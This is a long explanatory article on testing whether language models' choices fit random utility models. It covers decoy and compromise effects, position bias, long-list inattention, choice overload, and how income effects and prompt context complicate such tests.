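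Each model took 30 tests, one for each combination of five sets and six formats. The models passed 25.2 on average at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 at temperature 2.0, though Gemma 3 27B passed only five or six. Song and colleagues attribute the rise with temperature to choices moving towards 50/50, which always fits a RUM, and not to more coherent preferences. When 12 of the models could see their ten most recent choices, their average fell from 26.4 to 16.7.

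In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. Each set contained seven violations, each of a different principle such as fairness or loyalty. The triangle inequalities aren't a sufficient test for seven options, so they searched for weights on all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities. Six sets in two orders gave 12 tests per model and 60 in total.

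The choices fitted a RUM in only 13 of the 60 tests, although the majority choices followed a single order in 36. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each passed five of their 12 tests, Grok 4.1 Fast passed three, and Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed none.

Position bias may explain part of the difference, because Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Reversing the order changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second from last in the other.

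The test is also very strict when a model's choices are nearly deterministic. If the model picks a over b and b over c 99.99% of the time, it must pick a over c at least 99.98% of the time, so 99.97% would fail. Wasson and colleagues don't report distances to the RUM set, so we can't tell how many of the 47 failures were this small.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets of probabilities for each model, four of the five models fitted a RUM, including Gemini, which had failed every separate test. They call this an aggregation artifact. As with pooled choosers, averaging can hide a violation but can't create one. However, their average combined different moral examples as well as the two orders. Averaging only the two orders within each set would show how much of the failure comes from position bias.

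### What pairs cannot show

Suppose a chooser splits 50/50 on every pair among a, b and c. It might use the rankings abc and cba half the time each, and so never pick b when offered all three. Or it might rank b first half the time and last the other half, with either order of a and c equally likely, and so pick b half the time when offered all three. We therefore can't predict from pairwise choices alone how often it will pick b from the full menu.

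The same ambiguity affects the number of orderings inside a model. In the mixture of Chawla and colleagues, two exactly opposite orderings with equal weight predict a 50/50 split for every pair, and so does a single component that always chooses at random. Offering three options could tell them apart, because a chooser that follows one of two strictly opposite orderings would never pick the middle option, while a uniformly random chooser would pick it a third of the time.

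Above all, pairs can't show whether a third option changes how a model chooses between the first two. A model might choose evenly between the options in every pair but pick option *a* 60% of the time from the full menu. This would violate regularity, but the pairwise data wouldn't show it. Detecting such a change requires a larger menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses one to test whether the odds between two options stay the same when a clearly worse third is added. McCausland and colleagues note that even when choices satisfy the Block–Marschak inequalities, changing the probabilities in any one menu can always produce a violation.

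## What have tests across menus found in language models?

Studies that offer language models three or more options have found choices that no stable random utility could produce. The largest study rejected random utility for both models it tested, but it doesn't show which menus caused the rejection. Smaller studies identify more specific patterns, such as models choosing a job candidate more often when a slightly worse one also applies.

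### The watch experiment

Chang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among 18 Apple Watches. They used 8,807 menus: all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three, and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, or about 17.6 million times in total. They picked these two models because both were fairly advanced and cheap enough to query that many times.

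The prompt told the model to buy exactly one watch for itself. Each watch had a one-line description with its series, case size, colour, strap, condition and price. For example, one was a new 46mm Series 11 in Jet Black for $329, and another a new 42mm Series 11 in Rose Gold for $299. The prompt specified no budget or tastes. The watches appeared in a new random order in every query.

The test rejected a RUM for both models:

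| Model | Distance to the RUM set | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |

With 10,000 bootstrap draws, a p-value of 0.000 means that fewer than five draws gave a result as large as the observed one.

The distances look large partly because they add up departures over thousands of menus. GPT-6 Luna's distance is equivalent to one watch's share being about 10 percentage points too high in every menu and another's being about 10 points too low. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the equivalent is about 5 points. These are averages, so some menus may fit well while others are much further off.

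The two intervals don't overlap. Each has at most a 5% chance of missing the true distance, so the difference between the models is significant at the 10% level.

DeepSeek's distance may be smaller because its answers are more random, not because its preferences are more stable. Mixing any choices with uniformly random ones brings them closer to a RUM. The interval widths support this explanation, since they reflect sampling error, which is larger when answers to the same menu vary more. Estimated from those widths, the chance that two answers to the same menu differ is a little under half for GPT-6 Luna and about 70% for DeepSeek.

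Chang and colleagues report a single distance for each model across all menus, so the failure could already be present in the pairs or appear only in longer lists. About two thirds of the menus contain between seven and eleven watches, which gives long lists most of the weight in that distance. Repeating the test on the pairs alone, and then on the pairs and sets of three, would help show where the failure begins without any new queries.

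### Workplace decisions by GPT-4o-mini

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, reports a smaller benchmark with separate results for each task. It tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on routing customer support tickets, responding to technical alerts, moderating content, screening job applicants and handling purchase requests. Each task had five possible actions, ten cases and five versions of the system prompt, which ranged from a bare instruction to a set of if/then rules.

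For each case and prompt, the model chose from 15 menus: all ten pairs of actions and five of the ten sets of three. It answered each menu once at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 0.7. The first two results columns in the table show the share of case-prompt combinations that passed. The RUM column averages over the five prompts, and its figure for purchase requests comes from incomplete data. The last column counts how often adding a third action reversed the choice between the other two at temperature 0.

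| Task | Fits one ranking (temperature 0) | Fits a RUM (temperature 0.7) | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 88% | 54% | 3 |
| Technical alerts | 92% | 74% | 2 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 60% | 9 |
| Job applicants | 74% | 62% | 15 |
| Purchase requests | 84% | 61% | 8 |

PrefGraph describes no bootstrap or other allowance for sampling error, which is large with 20 answers per menu. Suppose the model picks a over b 99% of the time, b over c 99% of the time, and a over c 98% of the time. A RUM fits these probabilities exactly. But in about 22% of samples, the model will pick a over b and b over c all 20 times and pick c over a at least once, and no RUM fits those frequencies. If the test requires an exact fit, the RUM pass rates are too low, and part of the drop from the temperature 0 column is sampling noise.

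Noise is a weaker explanation for the reversals, because answers at temperature 0 should hardly vary. Even at 0.7, answers were mixed on only 8% to 12% of menus. If an action loses to another in a pair but wins when a third is available, its share rises from 0 to 1, so the reversal breaks regularity as well as IIA.

In one case, a model screened a job applicant who had five years of Python experience but had never worked on distributed systems. The model chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold", but chose "hold" when it could also reject the applicant outright. PrefGraph attributes this to the compromise effect, since adding rejection made holding the middle option. In content moderation, adding a lenient action tended to make the model stricter, while adding an extreme one made it more moderate.

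The order of the actions could also explain the example. PrefGraph does not mention shuffling them, and the action the model chose is second in both menus as printed.

### Decoys that raise another option's share

Experiments with decoys test regularity more directly, because they measure an option's share before and after a third option appears. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one task, the job was nursing, and the prompt described clinical decision-making and patient care as equally important. The candidates had these years of experience:

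| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The decoy is worse than the target on both criteria but better than the competitor on patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov compared the target's share with and without the decoy for six occupations, averaging over the possible orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's answer probabilities directly and sampled 600 answers from GPT-4 for each choice.

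With the decoy present, GPT-3.5 chose the target more often in all six occupations, and GPT-4 did so in five. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, GPT-4 did so only when the decoy had the same degree as the target. The effect was larger in GPT-4 on average, and it persisted when the prompt warned against decoys. Adding the decoy raised the target's own share, which violates regularity and so rules out every RUM. The results also suggest that an applicant could improve their chances by submitting a second, slightly worse CV.

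GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. It chose the target more often when the third candidate was more extreme, for example with one year of experience in one skill and eight in the other. A RUM can account for the weaker form of the effect but not for this one, because the target's own share increased.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects in several GPT models. In a repulsion effect, adding the decoy increases choices of the competitor instead of the target. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) notes that attraction and repulsion both break regularity. A similarity effect need not break it, because the new option just takes most of its share from the options it resembles. The grey watch, for example, took choices only from the black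 one.

People show the attraction effect too, but it can be small outside the laboratory. In 3.6 million wine purchases from UK grocery stores, Devine et al. (2025) found that inferior decoys changed preferences by roughly 1%.

### When only IIA fails

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that, across the models, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) was the axiom satisfied least well. A failure of IIA alone rules out only the logit among random utility models.

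In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) help to separate the two kinds of failure by testing Jev, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. The tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wanted, had correct answers. For each text, the researchers offered the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third label. They averaged over label orders and repeated each measurement to separate real changes from random variation between calls.

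One of the added labels was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. On the texts where both original labels had a real chance, the average probabilities were:

| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong answer | 34.4% | 23.6% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | – | 12.4% |

A logit model predicts that the correct answer's share would fall to about 49% if the paraphrase were as attractive as the original wording. That share hardly changed, because the paraphrase drew mostly from the wrong answer. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but neither original label gained share, so a random utility model (RUM) fits the averages.

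For individual texts, though, regularity often failed. An added label from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic among banking requests, received at most 0.1% of the probability but typically changed the odds between the original two labels by a factor of about 1.2. That would raise one of two equally likely labels from 50% to about 55%. The direction of the change varied by text, so the changes mostly cancelled in the average.

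Rajput and colleagues ran the same experiment on an open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with every label listed in the prompt. Adding one label typically changed the model's odds by a factor of two to three, a much larger change than Jev's.

### Comparison with the other options

These failures may occur because the model judges each option by comparing it with the others on the menu. Suppose a recruiter ranks the nurses on each skill, adds up each nurse's ranks, and picks the nurse with the lowest total. Without the decoy, the target and the competitor each come first on one skill and second on the other, so they tie at 3. The decoy comes last on clinical decision-making but second on patient care, which pushes the competitor down to third on patient care. The competitor's total rises to 4 while the target's stays at 3, so the recruiter picks the target.

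Adding ranks in this way can't explain the compromise effect, because a middle option that comes second on both attributes has the same total, 4, as an extreme option that comes first on one and third on the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a model that adds ranks linearly. GPT-4 showed signs of both effects, so it would have to compare options in some other way. For example, a decoy could act as information, as in *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), where adding an inferior option provides information in favour of the option that beats it.

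If comparing options causes the failures, they should appear as soon as a menu grows from two options to three, and they should depend on where the third option lies relative to the other two. They should also disappear if the model judges each option separately.

Rajput and colleagues tested this last prediction by asking Jev a yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then changed the ratio between the original two "yes" probabilities by about 2% at most. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from a list. Comparing the labels made Jev's probabilities unstable, but apparently also helped it find the right answer.

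### Overlooking options in long lists

Language models may also fail to consider every option when the list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families between 5 and 160 candidate answers, only one of them correct. Accuracy fell steadily as the list grew. This alone isn't evidence against a random utility model, because regularity allows the correct answer to be chosen less often when options are added.

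As the lists of candidates grew longer, the models increasingly chose answers from near the top. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues identified the wrong answer that Llama 3.1 (8B) rated highest, then inserted the correct answer at different places in a list of 80. The later the correct answer came, the more often the model chose the wrong one.

The length of the text doesn't explain the whole decline. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text while keeping the number of candidates fixed. Llama's accuracy rose by an average of about 1 percentage point on HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, and fell by 6.5 points on a medical task. With 160 candidates, splitting the list into small groups or combining answers from several shuffled lists raised accuracy by roughly 20 points on both tasks.

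A model that overlooks options can break regularity even if it has one fixed ranking. Suppose it prefers a to b and b to c, but reads only the first two options in a shuffled list. It always picks a when the options are {a, b}. When c is added, option a comes last in a third of the shuffles, so the model misses it and picks b. Adding c therefore raises b's share from zero to a third.

By contrast, a RUM can still fit if the language model notices each option with the same probability in every menu and picks a default when it notices none. Each set of options it might notice corresponds to a ranking with those options first, then the default, then the rest, and the probabilities of these rankings don't change with the menu. Inattention can therefore make a RUM fail only if the language model's attention depends on which other options are listed or how many there are.

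Attention can also work through a shortlist. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025), the chooser first narrows the menu to a shortlist, then picks from it by a logit. If a longer menu makes the chooser stricter, so that the shortlist shrinks from three options to two of the same three, those two become more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity.

If overlooked options caused the failure in the watch experiment, choices from pairs and sets of three should fit a RUM much better than choices from the long menus. Weaker watches should also gain share as the list grows, and most choices from long lists should come from the top.

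But longer lists can also cause failures without this pattern. Rajput and colleagues kept the correct label and its rival in the first two positions while they added up to 253 others. When the added labels were unrelated, the odds between the first two typically changed by a factor of about 1.3 with four labels and 2.8 with 255. On average, the odds shifted toward the rival, and the unrelated labels received 6.8% of the probability. If we apply those averages to an even split, the correct label would fall to 39% and its rival would rise to 54%. The rival's rise would break regularity, even though neither label was far down the list.

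### Choice overload

In choice overload, a longer menu makes people more likely to take a default, such as buying nothing. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2024) describes a supermarket experiment in which 12% of customers bought jam when a stall displayed six kinds, but 2% did when it displayed 24. The share of people who bought nothing rose with the number of jams, so no random utility model fits these choices.

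Limited attention doesn't easily explain this, because overloaded customers could ignore most of the jams and choose from the rest.

Overload can occur even when the default's share falls as options are added. Suppose 20% of people prefer each of a, b and c to the default when that option is the only alternative, and 40% choose something other than the default when any two are available. Under a RUM, the three groups of 20% can't overlap, so at least 60% must choose something other than the default when all three are available. If only 50% do, the default is chosen more often than a RUM allows, even though its share has dropped from 60% with two alternatives to 50% with three.

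Dean and colleagues tested for choice overload on 1,832 people, who could keep seven points or switch to a sum written out in words, such as "two plus six minus four minus three". Each menu offered the default and one, two or all 12 of the sums. People kept the default 22.3% of the time in the full menu and 70.7% on average in the small ones. But in several small menus that contained a sum worth more than seven points, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full menu. This suggests overload, which comparing the averages would miss.

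The test rejected a RUM, with a p-value of zero to the precision of the bootstrap. Dean and colleagues then widened the model to allow some people to switch to the default in the full menu only, but the test still rejected it (p = 0.005). When they also allowed switching in the menus with two sums, the model fitted the data (p = 0.65). Overload therefore seems to have begun in menus with only two sums and a default.

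In a language model, the default could be a refusal, "none of these", or a routine action such as leaving a support ticket open. As the menu grew, overload would raise only the default's share, and the other options' shares would stay the same or fall. Overload is unlikely to explain the watch experiment, because the prompt offered no default and forbade refusals. It could apply only if the models treated one of the watches as a fallback. Researchers could check by extending the RUM to allow switching to the default, as Dean and colleagues did, and seeing whether the extended model fits.

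### Rules that forbid some answers

PrefGraph found that GPT-4o-mini occasionally refused to pick any mild action in severe moderation cases. The consistency test counted these refusals as violations, but PrefGraph suggests reading them as a hard constraint. A fixed ban can fit a RUM if we count refusal as an option that is always available. For example, GPT-4o-mini could rank suspending the account first, refusing second, and issuing a warning or approving the post below that. It would then refuse when the menu contained only mild actions and suspend the account whenever the menu included that option.

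A rule causes a real failure of random utility when the answer it forbids depends on the menu. Suppose a shopping agent never buys the most expensive watch on the page. It won't buy a $300 watch when the only alternative costs $200, but it may buy it once a $400 watch appears. If it does, adding an option has raised the $300 watch's share above zero, which breaks regularity.

This looks like a compromise effect, but the rule predicts different shares. Under the rule, a watch has a share of zero whenever it is the most expensive, and it can be chosen once any more expensive watch is added, however good or bad the new watch is. If the model is comparing options instead, the $300 watch may have some share from the start, and the size of the increase should depend on what the $400 watch offers.

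## What is an income effect, and how does it enter the test?

In the menus so far, each option was the same wherever it appeared. Prices complicate this because buying an option means giving up money, and how much that matters can depend on how much money is left. An income effect is a change in choice probabilities caused by a change in the chooser's income while prices stay the same. Random utility models allow income effects of any size, but if we leave income out of the description of the options, an income effect can look like a violation of random utility.

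Suppose a chooser can buy one of several goods or keep the money. Choosing option x leaves

a(x) = income − price of x,

and keeping the money leaves the whole income. The utility of an option depends on the good and on a(x). The distribution of utility functions must now be the same for every combination of prices and income.

### When income cancels

Economists often assume that utility is quasi-linear, meaning it equals the value of the good plus the money left. If a lamp costs $36 and is worth v dollars to the chooser, buying it gives a utility of v + income − 36, and keeping the money gives a utility equal to income. Income cancels, so the chooser buys whenever v is above 36. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 72, the chooser buys the lamp half the time at any income. With several goods, income cancels in the same way, and prices affect the choice only through their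 differences.

Suppose instead that utility is the square root of the money left, plus a value v for the lamp that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4.

| Income | Utility of keeping | Utility of buying | Buys if | Share that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 8 + v | v > 2 | 50% |
| $400 | 20 | 19.08 + v | v > 0.92 | 77% |

The price and the distribution of v are the same in both rows, so the rise of 27 percentage points is purely an income effect. Giving up $36 lowers utility by 2 units at the lower income and by 0.92 at the higher one.

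*Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) explains income effects by comparing how much an extra dollar adds to utility with and without the purchase. At an income of $100, an extra dollar adds 0.0625 to utility if the chooser has bought the lamp and 0.05 if not, so it moves 0.3% of choices towards the lamp. At $400 the two amounts are nearly equal, and an extra dollar moves 0.03% of choices.

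Researchers often justify quasi-linear utility on the grounds that the goods are cheap. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) recommends it when prices are small relative to income, and *Left-Digit Bias* (2026) uses it for goods such as cereals and household cleaning products. In the square-root example, a lamp costing $1 would get 98.7% of choices at an income of $100 and 99.4% at $400, so the income effect almost disappears. However, a low price isn't enough if tastes are very similar. If v only ranged from 0 to 0.1, the same increase in income would raise the $1 lamp's share from 50% to 75%.

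It is safer to check for an income effect than to assume there is none. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) included income in a regression of players' choices and found coefficients close to zero and statistically insignificant, as quasi-linear utility predicts.

### A false failure of regularity

Suppose a researcher offers the lamp or the money at an income of $100, and the lamp gets 50% of the choices. The researcher then adds a rug to the menu when the chooser's income is $400. At that income, the lamp would get 77% without the rug, and adding the rug lowers that share by ten points to 67%.

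If the researcher records the options only as "lamp", "rug" and "keep", adding the rug seems to raise the lamp's share from 50% to 67%. The Block–Marschak polynomial is then 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17, which is negative, so no RUM over these three labels fits. But at a constant income of $400, the polynomial would have been 0.77 − 0.67 = 0.10, which is the probability of ranking the rug first and the lamp second.

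The mistake is giving different options the same label. The first menu offered a lamp with $64, or $100 alone. The second offered a lamp with $364, $400 alone, or a rug with the remaining money. No option appears in both menus, so regularity does not restrict how the two shares compare.

*Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) describes the general problem. If x stands for different things in two menus, a chooser can seem to prefer x to y and also y to x without having cyclic preferences.

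Listing the price next to each good doesn't solve this problem, since the lamp cost $36 both times. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) use a utility function that depends on the goods bought and the amount spent on them. They warn that this function may change if the consumer unexpectedly receives a fortune, because spending $36 then means giving up something less valuable.

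Describing the options as goods plus money left removes the false failure, but these two menus can then no longer test whether the choices come from a RUM. We can rank all three options from the second menu above both options from the first, and order each group however we like. So whatever the shares in the two menus are, some RUM fits them. To get a useful test, the researcher has to keep income fixed while changing the menu, or choose prices and incomes that make some of the options comparable.

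### What random utility says when income changes

The main source of comparability is that more money is better. Bhattacharya (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, worked out what this implies for a choice between buying and not buying. Apart from technical conditions, the choices fit a random utility model exactly when two things hold:

- Leaving more money after buying, with the same money after not buying, never lowers the share that buys.
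- Leaving more money after not buying, with the same money after buying, never raises that share.

Lowering the price changes only the money left after buying. In the square-root example, with an income of $100, cutting the price from $36 to $19 raises the lamp's share from 50% to 75%.

We raise price and income by the same amount so that only a non-buyer's money changes. At an income of $121 and a price of $57, a buyer still has a lamp and $64, but a non-buyer now has $121 instead of $100. The lamp's share falls from 50% to 25%.

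Both conditions are regularity in another form. If we add $121 alone to a menu that offers either a lamp with $64 or $100 alone, nobody would still take the $100, so the choice would in effect be between the lamp with $64 and the $121. Adding an option can't raise the lamp's share, so its share at the higher price and income can't exceed 50%.

By the same reasoning, only three of the six rankings of a lamp with $81, a lamp with $64, and $100 alone are possible, because the lamp with $81 must rank above the lamp with $64. The choice shares determine the probabilities of these three rankings: 50% of choosers would buy at either price, 25% would buy only at $19, and 25% wouldn't buy at either. If cutting the price had lowered the share that bought, the probability of buying only at $19 would have to be negative.

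These conditions don't restrict the income effect. When only income rises, the money left with the purchase and the money left without it both rise, and the share that buys may go up or down. Someone who becomes richer may buy more lamps and fewer bus tickets.

The conditions also limit predictions for unobserved prices and incomes. Someone who buys the lamp has $64 left at an income of $100 and a price of $36, at $121 and $57, and at $110 and $46. If the lamp's share is 50% in the first case and 25% in the second, it must lie between 25% and 50% in the third. The square-root model gives 38%.

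These conditions also apply to a fitted logit. If the score for buying contains a coefficient on price and another on income, neither the price coefficient nor the sum of the two can be positive. For example, coefficients of −1 on price and 1.5 on income would imply that more people buy when price and income both rise by a dollar, which wouldn't happen if everyone preferred more money to less.

### Symmetry means no income effects

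With more than two options, an older condition compares how changes to one option affect another. Write s(k) for the share of option k. In 1978 Daly and Zachary gave conditions for choice shares to come from random utility, including

∂s(k)/∂a(l) = ∂s(l)/∂a(k) for every two options k and l.

If choosing l leaves the chooser a little more money, k loses as many choices as l would lose if choosing k left the same extra money. So a small increase in the price of the lamp moves as many choices to the rug as the same increase in the price of the rug moves to the lamp. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, after a similar condition for goods that people can buy in any quantity.

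Symmetry holds when utility is quasi-linear. The choosers who switch between k and l are those for whom the two are almost tied for first place. A cent is worth the same utility with either option, so adding a cent to k moves as many of these choosers as adding a cent to l.

Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, proved that symmetry is equivalent to the absence of income effects. The harder direction is that symmetry rules them out. An earlier draft, Bhattacharya (2020), in *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models*, proves this by solving a differential equation, but the main idea takes only a few steps:

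1. The shares add up to one. If a(l) rises by a tiny amount, l gains exactly what the other options lose together.
2. By symmetry, each other option k loses as much from this as l would lose from the same rise in a(k).
3. So l's gain from a rise in a(l) equals its total loss from equal rises in all the other amounts.
4. A rise in income increases all these amounts equally. The gain and the losses cancel, and l's share stays the same.

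The argument needs symmetry for every pair, including pairs that involve keeping the money. Checking only the goods for sale isn't enough.

The square-root choosers fail the symmetry condition. At an income of $100, an extra dollar for keeping the money would lower the probability of buying the lamp by 1.25 percentage points, while an extra dollar for buying it would lower the probability of keeping the money by 1.56 points. The difference, 0.31 points, is the income effect of one dollar. These choosers fit a random utility model by construction, so the symmetry condition can test for income effects but not for whether a random utility model fits.

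### A weaker condition that allows income effects

Bhattacharya's replacement for symmetry applies to additive random utility models, in which the utility of each option is a function of the money left, h(a), plus a random term that doesn't depend on money. h can be any increasing function and can differ between options. The random terms can be correlated, so the model doesn't imply IIA.

The two cross-effects can now differ, because a dollar may be worth more utility with one option than with the other. Bhattacharya shows that their ratio is

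[∂s(k)/∂a(l)] / [∂s(l)/∂a(k)] = h′(a(l)) / h′(a(k)),

where h′ is the slope of each option's own function. The ratio can depend only on the money left with k and with l. In the square-root example, the effect of an extra dollar for keeping is 1.25/1.56 = 0.8 times the effect of an extra dollar for buying, which equals the ratio of the slopes, 0.05/0.0625.

This gives a test that works even with income effects. A researcher can put the rug back on the menu, vary its price, and measure the ratio of the cross-effects between the lamp and keeping the money at each price. When the rug is more attractive, the model chooses the other two options less often, so both cross-effects may shrink, but their ratio must stay at 0.8.

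Two more conditions complete the list. First, each option's share must rise with the money left after choosing it and fall with the money left after choosing any other option. The second condition covers changes to several options at once and ensures that no group of choosers has a negative probability. With three options, it requires that a discount on the rug not reduce the share of choices that keep the money by more when the lamp is already discounted than when it isn't. Gul and Pesendorfer's interpretation of the Block–Marschak inequalities follows the same logic.

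If only the ratio condition fails, that is evidence against the additive form, but not against random utility in general. Suppose half the choosers value money by its square root and half value it linearly. The ratio then depends on how many of each group are close to switching between the lamp and keeping the money. A rug that attracts mainly one group can change the ratio, even though the distribution of preferences is stable.

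### Conditions that need no derivatives

The symmetry and ratio conditions concern tiny price changes, which no data set contains. Yang and Kopylov (*Random Quasi-Linear Utility*, 2023) object to the Daly–Zachary conditions for this reason and because some familiar distributions of values, such as the uniform, don't always have the required derivatives. Their own conditions compare choice shares at ordinary, separate prices. Yang and Kopylov describe each option as a good and its cost, where a negative cost is a payment to the chooser.

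One condition is regularity, together with a rule that nobody buys a good when the same good is on the menu at a lower price. A second condition, cross-price neutrality, replaces symmetry. It requires that cutting the price of option l by some amount reduce the share of k by at least as much as raising the price of k by that amount would increase the share of l. The two changes in share can differ because some choosers who would leave k for a cheaper l would switch to a third option if k became more expensive.

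At an income of $100, paying $21 to square-root choosers who don't buy the lamp lowers the lamp's share from 50% to 25%. Raising the lamp's price by $21 instead lowers its share to 14%, so the share that keeps the money rises by 36 points. Cross-price neutrality fails because it requires the first change, 25 points, to be at least as large as the second, 36 points.

Joint monotonicity, a third condition, rules out patterns like this invented one, where income is fixed:

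| Prices | Share that keeps the money |
|---|---|
| Lamp and rug at full price | 50% |
| Only the lamp discounted | 40% |
| Only the rug discounted | 40% |
| Both discounted | 25% |

No RUM in which choosers prefer more money can produce these shares, even with income effects. Every discount lowers the share that keeps the money, as expected. But in such a RUM, 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.25 would be the probability that a chooser refuses both goods at full price but would buy either one at a discount. The sum is −0.05, and a probability can't be negative.

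This also qualifies Bhattacharya's remark that, with finitely many budgets, only the condition that shares move in the right direction restricts the data. The remark is correct for a choice between buying and not buying, but in the table four budgets are enough to reject every such RUM, even though the shares can all move in the right direction.

Yang and Kopylov's last two conditions are technical. One requires that almost no one choose the more expensive good when the price difference is large enough, and the other deals with ties. All five conditions hold if and only if the choices come from random quasi-linear utility.

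Such choices also determine the distribution of values uniquely. Suppose the lamp costs $36 and the rug costs $50. The share that buys neither is the share of choosers who value the lamp at $36 or less and the rug at $50 or less. By varying the two prices, a researcher can work out how the values of the lamp and the rug are related across choosers. Fishburn's example showed that choices from menus without prices can leave this kind of question unanswered.

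Yang and Kopylov adapt the axiom of revealed stochastic preference to quasi-linear utility for a limited set of menus. In their version, the probabilities of a list of choices can add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that any one chooser with quasi-linear utility would make.

The square-root choosers fail this test too. When the lamp costs $36 and keeping the money earns a $21 payment, they buy the lamp 25% of the time. When the lamp costs $57, they keep the money 86% of the time. A quasi-linear chooser makes the first choice only if the lamp is worth more than $57 to them, and the second only if it is worth $57 or less. These conditions can't both hold, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 111%. Some RUM over goods and remaining money still fits these choices.

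In a starker example from Yang and Kopylov, a chooser takes one good whenever it is free and never when it costs anything, whatever the other good's price. A single ranking of goods with their costs can explain this, but no quasi-linear utility can.

### Budgets and the independence of preferences

Consumers often divide their spending among several goods instead of picking one. Kitamura and Stoye designed their test for this case, where each menu is a budget containing every combination of goods the consumer can afford. Income effects need no special treatment because a richer consumer has a larger menu.

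Suppose a consumer has $12 to spend on food and services. In the first year, food costs $1 a unit and services cost $2. In the second year, the prices are swapped. The two budget lines cross at 4 units of each.

Someone who buys 2 units of food and 5 of services in the first year spends all $12. If the same person buys 5 units of food and 2 of services in the second year, no single utility function can explain both purchases if the consumer always prefers more, because each combination would have cost only $9 in the year when the consumer chose the other. More generally, no such consumer can buy more than 4 units of that year's more expensive good in both years. If 60% of consumers bought more than 4 units of it in the first year and 60% in the second, the shares would add up to 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no stable distribution of preferences would fit. In the British spending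 data, Kitamura and Stoye found a similar sum of 1.006 for one pair of years, but the excess over 1 was not statistically significant.

The point where the lines cross divides each of them into two sections, called patches. For the test, we only need to know how often consumers choose from each patch. This makes the number of options finite, but we can't allow every ranking of the patches the way we would with watches. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting*, list all 24 rankings of the four patches in a two-budget example. Only eight describe consumers who always spend their whole budget. Consumers with any of the other 16 would choose something inside at least one budget and leave money unspent.

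The test also assumes that the distribution of preferences is the same for every budget. This is doubtful in survey data, since households that spend more may have different tastes. Kitamura and Stoye therefore allow preferences and spending to be related, as long as the two are independent given a further variable, which they estimate using household income. They still assume that the samples for all the budgets come from the same population, and say that this assumption can't be dropped completely.

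An experimenter can avoid the survey problem by assigning incomes at random. Bhattacharya defines the relevant probability as the share of the population that would buy if everyone had the same given income and faced the same price. Comparing people who are already rich with people who are already poor may give a different answer.

Even with random assignment, the income itself can change tastes. *Individual Welfare Analysis* (2023) keeps quasi-linear utility but lets the taste parameters differ between income groups. On this approach, the lamp's share could rise from 50% to 77% because more people value it above $36 when they have $400. The square-root model explains the same rise with unchanged tastes, and we can't tell from the two shares alone which explanation is right.

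Raising the price and income together can sometimes help distinguish stable preferences from a change in tastes. If both go up by $21, stable preferences don't allow the lamp's share to rise, because buyers still end up with the lamp and $64, while non-buyers have $21 more than before. If the share rose from 50% to 60%, we could reject stable preferences, but a change in tastes could explain the result. If it fell to 25%, either could explain it.

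## Do context and framing in a prompt act like income?

A stated budget can act like income in a language model's choices if the model values leftover money, but most other context variables can't. A change in context may alter the consequences of each option, the tastes the model should act on, or only the presentation, and each kind of change has different implications for a test of random utility.

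### One prompt changed in three ways

Suppose we tell a shopping agent that its user has $100 and keeps any money the agent doesn't spend. Answer A buys a lamp for $36 and answer B buys nothing. The agent buys the lamp half the time. We then make one change at a time, with these invented results:

| Change to the prompt | What the user can end up with | Lamp's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lamp and $64, or $100 | 50% |
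| The user has $400 | Lamp and $364, or $400 | 77% |
| The user is a student who wants to spend as little as possible | Lamp and $64, or $100 | 20% |
| "Buy nothing" comes first, as answer A | Lamp and $64, or $100 | 62% |

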